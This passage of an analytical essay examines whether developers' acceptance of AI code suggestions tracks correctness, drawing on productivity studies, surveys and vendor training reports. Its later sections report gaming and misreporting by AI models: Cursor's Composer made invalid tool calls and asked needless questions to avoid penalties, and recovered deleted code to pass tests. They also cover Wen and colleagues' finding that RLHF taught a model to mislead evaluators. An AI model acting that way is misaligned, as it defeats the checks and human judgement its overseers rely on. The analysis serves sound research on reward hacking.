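Asking developers whether an assistant helps them takes less time and money than tracking code for months, as the studies of later bug fixes did. If developers were happier with an assistant when its code was better, their answers could help show whether a high acceptance rate is a good sign. On the correctness view, satisfaction should follow code quality, while on the other two views it should follow convenience or how good the code looks.

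### What acceptance predicted in GitHub's survey

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, by Albert Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub, provides the best-known evidence linking acceptance to satisfaction. In early 2022 they emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 replies (about 12%) to four weeks of telemetry. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the 12 ratings to measure perceived productivity.

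| Measure from telemetry | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 |
| Accepted suggestions per hour | 0.21 |
| Share of shown suggestions accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Share of accepted suggestions mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.04 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.00 |

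Acceptance rate was the best predictor, but it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the score (0.24 squared). Retention after ten minutes, as strictly defined in the last row, had no relation to the score. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because the median respondent had accepted 293 suggestions, enough to measure a personal retention rate fairly well. Developers who reworked much of what they accepted seem to have been as satisfied as those who left it unchanged.

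The later version of the study, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, concludes that the gains come less from correct suggestions than from suggestions that are useful starting points. This fits the effort view, but it goes further than the data allow, because nobody ran or reviewed the code to see whether it was correct. The telemetry recorded only what people accepted and kept, and the survey recorded only what they thought. Perhaps Copilot was right more often in some people's work, and those people accepted more and felt more productive for that reason.

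Only one of the 12 statements was about quality, namely that the respondent's code was better with Copilot than it would have been without it. Developers with more experience, and those more proficient in their main language, were less inclined to agree. They may be better judges of code, or their own code may leave less room for improvement.

Junior developers accepted more suggestions and reported larger gains. Experience doesn't explain the correlation between acceptance and reported gains, though, because it held within every experience group, ranging from 0.14 to 0.27. General enthusiasm for AI could still raise both a person's acceptance rate and the gains they report.

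Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They note that splitting every suggestion in half would double the number of acceptances without helping anyone. They also cite an experiment in which Copilot had no measurable effect on task time, although the 25 participants liked it.

### Felt and measured speed

METR, which also ran the maintainer reviews described earlier, conducted a larger test of whether such feelings are accurate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

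| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The trial measured time, which partly reflects code quality here. Developers worked on each task until they were satisfied, then made any changes that the project's reviewers asked for. The pull requests looked similar in quality with and without AI, so poor AI code would have shown up mainly as extra work before the merge.

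The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning AI output, yet they thought the AI had saved them time.

The developers had a good idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster than it was.

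The measured slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom were also in the first trial.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
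| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. It calls the new data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement and is redesigning the study.

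The slowdown therefore no longer describes current tools after the second experiment, but it is still unclear whether developers can tell how much AI helps them. If the returning developers now save 18% of their time, their old belief that AI saved them 20% has become nearly correct without any improvement in their judgement. Comparing times has also become less informative about quality, since some participants said that the finished work differed, for example in how many tests they wrote.

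Developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up have meanwhile grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times across three questions. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as a dashboard that is quick to build but not very important.

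METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. But METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had both surveyed people and measured the same effect in them, so nobody knows how far to discount current estimates.

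### Code quality after adoption

GitHub tested Copilot's effect on code quality more directly in a randomised trial it published in November 2024. In the trial, 202 experienced developers wrote part of a web server for restaurant reviews, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot were 56% more likely to pass all ten tests. Reviewers who didn't know which code was written with Copilot also rated the Copilot group's code 2% to 4% higher on qualities such as readability.

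GitHub also reported fewer errors per line, but it defined an error as code that was hard to understand and excluded bugs that stop a program from working. The software developer Dan Cîmpianu criticised this definition and the choice of task, a kind of program that many online tutorials explain and that would have been in the model's training data. The test results are stronger evidence, and they suggest that Copilot could improve correctness on a small, familiar task. Little can be inferred from them about large projects, where new code has to fit in with existing code.

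Researchers have compared projects before and after they adopted an assistant. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used configuration files that Cursor users add to a project to identify 806 open-source projects that had started using Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched these with 1,380 projects that had been developing in a similar way but showed no sign of Cursor.

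Their method, difference-in-differences, measures only the change beyond what happened in the comparison projects. If static analysis warnings rose from 100 to 110 in the comparison projects and from 100 to 143 in the projects using Cursor, the estimated effect would be 30%, because 143 is 30% more than 110.

He and colleagues estimated that after projects adopted Cursor, warnings rose 30% and code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose 41%. Both increases lasted. Projects also added three to five times as many lines in the first month, so a developer who judged Cursor by that month would have had good reason to be very pleased, but this gain had disappeared after two months. Further analysis suggested that the increases in warnings and complexity had slowed later work.

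The 30% is a rise in total warnings, not warnings per line. A project that grows faster will collect more warnings even if its code is as good as before, and many warnings aren't bugs. The result for complexity is firmer, because it remained after He and colleagues adjusted for the projects' pace of development. Projects may also adopt Cursor just as they begin a big expansion, and matching them on past activity can't fully correct for that. The median project had only three contributors.

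These problems would be hard to see in acceptance records. He and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that Claude Code had generated. Each of those changes may have been reasonable to merge, but many such changes together can make a project harder to work on.

Data from companies show a similar gap between how developers feel and what happens when their code is reviewed and used. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found in its 2025 survey that most individuals felt AI had boosted their work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, compares this finding with telemetry from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. The telemetry showed a steep rise in time spent reviewing pull requests. By May 2026, Faros's data on 22,000 developers showed that individual gains had persisted,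 but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

Higher output alone would raise the number of bugs per developer. Incidents per pull request is a fairer measure, but pull requests have been getting bigger, so each one is more likely to contain a mistake. Faros's figures are good evidence that problems have increased overall, but weaker evidence that AI code is worse line for line.

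CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for software teams, has seen something similar across 28 million runs. According to O'Reilly, activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch, the shared version of the code, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. A failed build can be useful because it catches an error before release, but the failures suggest that much of the extra code wasn't ready when developers submitted it.

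### What developers say about trust and checking

Many developers report large gains from AI tools, but they also distrust them a lot. Dubach reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of developers said they didn't trust AI output, and 66% complained of answers that were almost right. Favourable views of AI tools had fallen from 70% to 60%, even though models had improved considerably over the same period. Expectations may have risen faster than the models improved, or more reluctant developers may have started using the tools.

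Most of the other surveys come from companies that sell code-checking products and have a commercial interest in showing that developers don't check enough. Sonar, which sells static analysis, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). According to ITPro, 96% did not fully trust AI code to be functionally correct, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing.

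The latest evidence, from November 2026, is more detailed. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI code before merging | 82% |
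| They understand the intent of AI code but not every detail | 58% |
| They mostly check that it runs and passes tests | 11% |
| They are very confident that they understand AI changes as thoroughly as human ones | 26% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |
| Reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny | 68% |

Sonar's figure and the 82% can both be correct because a commit comes before a merge. Developers may commit AI code without reading it because they expect someone to review the pull request. A vendor that measures retention at the commit would count that code as kept before anyone had checked it.

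The 82% also covers very different kinds of review. A reviewer who understands what a change is meant to do could notice that it solves the wrong problem but still miss the condition that fails on a repeated number.

TestMu AI (2026), which sells software testing, reported the same month that 81% of the software teams it surveyed had merged AI code they didn't fully understand. Of the teams surveyed, 44% had seen more defects reach production, and only 41% checked AI code automatically before merging. The 81% is less alarming than it seems, because it includes teams that did this only once, and most teams have probably merged human code they didn't fully understand too. The 44% is more relevant to quality, but it relies on people's impressions, and the increase in defects could have several causes.

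### Distrusting AI code and accepting it anyway

A developer who distrusts AI code but commits it without reading it isn't necessarily being inconsistent. Someone who doesn't "fully trust" AI code could believe that half of it is wrong or only one piece in fifty. Few careful programmers would say they fully trust a colleague's code, or their own. Whether to commit a particular piece of code unread also depends on how much work it would take to check and what would happen if it were wrong.

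Let *r* be the chance that the code is wrong, *f* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the time the error would cost later, and *C* the time the check takes. Checking saves time on average only if

*r* × *f* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a developer thinks 5% of an agent's small changes are wrong. Checking a change takes five minutes and catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through takes up two hours of the developer's time. A check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 120 = 3.6 minutes on average, less than the five minutes it takes. The developer can sensibly accept every such change unread while sincerely saying in a survey that AI code can't be fully trusted. If the 5% estimate is right, about ten of every 200 accepted changes will be wrong.

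The result changes if other people bear most of the harm. If each error takes up ten hours of the whole company's time, the same check saves 18 minutes on average, but a developer who counts only their own two hours will still skip it. The developer may bear almost none of the harm from a vulnerability, because it often falls on customers, possibly years later.

Developers also don't apply their general estimate of *r* to every piece of code. Someone may believe that 5% of AI code is wrong and still feel almost certain that the function on the screen is correct because it looks fine. Kaufman and Murali found this kind of misplaced confidence in their experiment, as did Mousavi and colleagues in theirs. Distrusting AI code in general does little to protect developers when nothing about the particular code makes them suspicious.

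Workload and unclear responsibility also discourage careful review. In LeadDev's survey, 67% of respondents said that pull requests had grown, and CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that people skim because nobody can read all the code line by line. Approvers have less reason to look for errors if they don't expect to answer for them. When LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% chose the person who requested the change and only 14% chose the person who approved it.

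Managers can also overrule developers' doubts. Tricentis, another testing company, found in 2026 that 60% of organisations deployed untested code, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *60% of Global Organizations Deploying Untested Code Despite AI Advancements*. The main reasons included pressure from leaders to put speed first (32%) and more AI code than teams could fully test (30%). The share of organisations deploying untested code had been 63% the year before, so AI doesn't seem to have made the practice more common. However, organisations mostly called it accidental in 2025, and in 2026 they said they did it knowingly.

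Distrust does stop some code. LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) describes a vendor's study in which 35% of teams said they wouldn't ship AI code because they couldn't assess the risk. Rejecting AI code as a category can keep out good code along with bad, and it doesn't help the other teams decide which changes to read closely. Few companies could work that out from their own records, because 22% of respondents in LeadDev's November survey said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, while 30% said they tracked how many tokens their AI tools used.

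## What happens when assistants are trained to be accepted

Cursor has used reinforcement learning to train models directly on users' reactions, and GitHub has used acceptance rates to decide which models to release. Reinforcement learning makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward depends on developers accepting code, training favours anything that makes them accept it, which may include correct code, better-timed suggestions, or errors that are harder to see.

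### How training can spoil a useful measure

Assistant A from the earlier invented comparison is correct 60% of the time and has an acceptance rate of 33%. Training could raise that rate to 37.5% by making more suggestions correct, or by making the wrong ones more convincing:

| | Before training | More suggestions are correct | Errors are harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that are correct | 60% | 75% | 60% |
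| Correct suggestions accepted | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 15% | 15% | 26.25% |
| Acceptance rate | 33% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Wrongly accepted share | 18% | 10% | 28% |

Acceptance was a fairly good sign of correctness before training, but we can't tell from that which of the two changes training will cause, and the acceptance rate is the same either way. Which one occurs probably depends on what is left to improve. If a model makes many obvious mistakes, removing them is an easy way to increase acceptance. Once they are gone, more of the remaining gains in acceptance may come from timing, presentation and plausibility.

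Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In machine learning, the resulting behaviour is called reward hacking. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) defines this as scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Its example is an answer with invented references, which looks well sourced until someone checks them. Checking takes a lot of work, so the people whose ratings train the model usually skip it. They usually skip security reviews of accepted code for the same reason.

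### Cursor's reward for accepted suggestions

Jackson and colleagues (2025) describe how Cursor trains Tab, its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. The model makes somewhat varied suggestions, Cursor records which ones users accept, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make similar suggestions more likely. The algorithm works only with suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect users' reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours, before it can train again.

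In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *q* is the chance that the user accepts, then

expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75*q* − 0.25(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore pays only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Correctness matters only through its effect on *q*. The acceptance rates in this table are invented to show what that could mean:

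| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Average reward if shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 60% | 0.35 |
| Wrong but plausible | 40% | 0.15 |
| Correct but unfamiliar | 20% | −0.05 |
| Obviously wrong | 5% | −0.20 |

Training on this reward would teach the model to show the first two kinds of suggestion and withhold the other two. Users would see fewer obvious errors, as the correctness view predicts, but they would still see plausible errors and would miss correct suggestions that look strange to them. Some of those missed suggestions could be secure code. For example, a developer who has never needed to check a server's name against its certificate may well dismiss a suggestion that does so.

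The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated, and accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more. Jackson and colleagues don't mention any check of whether the code works.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Cursor could have raised the old model's acceptance rate by about 27% just by hiding 21% of its suggestions, if users would have rejected all the hidden ones. No real filter is that accurate, so the remaining suggestions probably became more acceptable too. Users benefit from fewer unwanted interruptions, but Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the accepted suggestions were correct more often,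 so we can't tell which column of the first table Cursor's training resembles.

### GitHub's move away from acceptance alone

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. In 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* explained that this could wrongly favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose users accept half of all ten-character suggestions and 30% of 60-character ones. The short suggestions have the higher acceptance rate, but each one shown adds an average of only five characters to the program, while each long one adds 18.

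GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures too, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. Its new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The model also responded with 35% less delay, which could explain some of the gain because a quick suggestion can arrive before the developer has typed the line.

Rewarding more than acceptance created a new problem. An early version trained with reinforcement learning produced overlong suggestions padded with comments, the notes in code that the computer ignores. GitHub doesn't identify which part of the reward caused this, but comments would score well because they can't crash a program or fail a test, and developers have little reason to delete them. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

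Copilot's models also have to pass several checks before release. GitHub inserts their suggestions into projects with good tests and measures how often the code builds and passes those tests. A separate language model judges style and relevance, and employees try the models in their own work. During training, GitHub rewarded code that compiles, fits the task and saves effort. It still planned to improve its rewards for passing builds and tests, so in 2025 it probably used tests more to screen finished models than to train them.

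GitHub relied less on users' approval when it trained another Copilot feature, which predicts the developer's next edit. A large reasoning model graded each proposed edit for correctness and for how easy the change was to read on screen. GitHub's engineers regularly examined the edits and revised the grading criteria when they noticed new kinds of unhelpful suggestions. This process should catch some errors that users miss, though an AI grader can miss errors too.

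Users' reactions still influenced which models GitHub released. The company trains dozens of candidates a month and tests the most promising ones on a small share of real requests. These are its results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the version it replaced. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes equal numbers of opportunities:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted in total |
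|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

The May and November models had much higher acceptance rates, but users accepted no more suggestions than before. The models showed fewer suggestions, which addressed developers' complaints about seeing too many. GitHub also says the new models are better in quality, but the published figures cover only how often the models made suggestions and how users responded.

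Choosing models by acceptance rate is a milder form of training for acceptance. GitHub tested nearly 30 candidates in the summer of 2025 before one was good enough to replace the May model. If some candidates' errors were harder to see, developers would have accepted more of their code, giving those candidates an advantage. The effect should be much weaker than in Cursor's training, where an algorithm adjusts the model after a vast number of individual reactions.

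### Training an agent on live use

In 2026, Cursor extended its method from autocomplete to Composer, the model it built for its coding agent. (The product is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that Cursor did this mainly because a company can build a realistic copy of a programmer's computer for a model to practise on, but can't realistically simulate the programmer.

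Cursor collects billions of tokens of live use, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs the new version on CursorBench and other tests, and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, this training produced modest improvements in Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
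| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

More correct code could explain the first two changes, but the faster responses could also have made users happier. Cursor did not report how many errors the retained edits contained.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call before training, so an invalid call earned no reward or penalty. If an attempt at a hard task had a 30% chance of earning one point and a 70% chance of losing one, it would average −0.4, which is worse than zero. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and did so until Cursor started counting them as failures.

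The second exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a reply that asked a question and changed no code could not lose points for bad code. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise asking too often, and the share of replies with edits fell. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

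Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. Each exploit therefore reveals a flaw in the reward. This argument is good for behaviour that gets in users' way but less convincing for errors they don't notice. Even in the case of the clarifying questions, it was Cursor's monitoring that revealed the problem.

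Most sessions are short, so users' reactions also tend to reach Cursor within an hour of an edit. Most vulnerabilities would come to light much later, so a vulnerable edit usually gets the same reward as a secure one. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning less often to judge a complete result. Their feedback should then better reflect whether the program does what they wanted, but not whether it is secure.

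### An experiment on misleading evaluators

The most direct evidence that training can make wrong code more convincing comes from an experiment with a small, now very outdated model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine the reward. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they used an automatic substitute.

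In a pilot study, evaluators judged programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests supplied with each problem. The problems came from APPS, a set of difficult programming exercises with an average of 34 tests each. This substitute for human judgement correlated with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

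The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. Ten students with Python experience judged programs it had written before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

| | Before training | After training |
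|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs the evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the share of correct programs barely changed. *b*, as defined earlier, rose by 18.3 points. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain these increases.

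The later programs were harder to judge. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them difficult to read and relied more on tests. They contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and they often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The later program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests but passed all of the evaluator's tests.

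Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for passing all the tests. Its programs became more correct, and its wrong programs misled evaluators much less than those of the model trained on two tests. This suggests that most of the harm came from rewarding the model for passing only two tests, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### Objections to the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the experiment's code. Most of them affect the other half of the experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The code cut the stories so short that in more than 86% of cases they no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, wasn't given the stories. The model being trained could therefore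 learn to give answers that sounded right, but it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

The programming half had milder versions of the same problem. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training or repeat any of the human evaluations. The model trained on all the tests misled people much less, presumably under the same limits, so the limits probably don't explain the whole effect, though they could have made it larger.

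The programming result also comes from only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors after the assistant's training, but the increase was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). Professional developers working on their own projects would know more about what the code should do, though they might spend far less than ten minutes checking it.

No later study seems to have repeated the human evaluation with programs from a newer model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, from November 2026, still calls Wen and colleagues' result the closest precedent for its own. Wen and colleagues' experiment is reasonable evidence that the effect can occur, but poor evidence of its size in a current assistant. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback,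 of which acceptance is one form.

Because the reward came from two easy tests, the experiment is arguably better evidence about inadequate testing than about human approval. It therefore also gives vendors reason to doubt that adding tests to the reward will solve the problem.

### Which defects a better reward can reach

Vendors can reasonably reply that they don't train on acceptance alone. Composer learns mostly in simulated projects, where its reward depends on correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team. Jain explains that when Cursor compares models on live use, it looks for several measures to move in the same direction and avoids optimising any single one. The changes of 2% to 3% in Composer 1.5 also suggest that training on users' reactions has a fairly small influence.

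Vendors have also been quick to correct bad behaviors they can see. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in comments, or using no tool except the terminal. The company watches for such behaviors and occasionally adds a reward to discourage one.

Models can exploit tests too. In some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a project and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the project's tests passed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered part of the deleted code by working out the format of a leftover cache file, and that in another task it reconstructed an outside component from its compiled version. Cursor found both workarounds with AI tools that monitor the training. Similar workarounds can inflate benchmark scores. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence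 gains* reports that Composer 2.5's score on one public benchmark fell from 74.7% to 54.0% when Cursor restricted access to published fixes.

In all these cases, the problem left a trace in a log, a count or a transcript. Vendors can change a reward to discourage a defect only if they have some way of detecting it:

| Problem | What can reveal it | Whether a better reward can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
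| Padding with comments | Counting comments | Yes, as GitHub did |
| Broken tool calls or too many questions | Logs of what the agent does | Yes, as Cursor did |
| A crash in ordinary use | Tests and users' error reports | Yes |
| A wrong result on a rare input | A test that uses that input | Only if someone writes the test |
| A well-known kind of vulnerability | A security scan or a simulated attack | Only if the result counts towards the reward |
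| A customer can open other customers' invoices | Someone who knows who should see what | Only with a test or review specific to that program |

Combining acceptance with ordinary tests helps little with the last three rows, because users and tests can miss the same defect. It could even slightly favour insecure code. Suppose an insecure database query and a secure one both pass the tests, but users accept the insecure one 40% of the time and the secure one 38%, because the secure one more often needs a small correction. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the insecure query would earn 0.15 on average and the secure one 0.13, so training would favour the insecure query.

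An imperfect security check could reverse this. If a scanner detects half of the insecure queries and each detection lowers the reward by 0.1, the average reward for an insecure query falls to 0.10, below that of the secure one. But if the model can learn which insecure patterns the scanner detects, training may remove only those, because undetected patterns would still receive a reward of 0.15.

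Detectors that read a model's internal activity may not catch the remaining errors either. Wen and colleagues tested one that had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. It did little better than chance on the programs that had misled their evaluators.

Expert reviews of a random sample of accepted code would at least show whether the share accepted wrongly was rising. If reviewers found defects in 10% of 400 accepted suggestions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, small enough to detect a large change between two versions of a model. A sample that size would be far too small to train on the way Cursor trains on acceptances. Neither Cursor nor GitHub describes such a check in its accounts of training.
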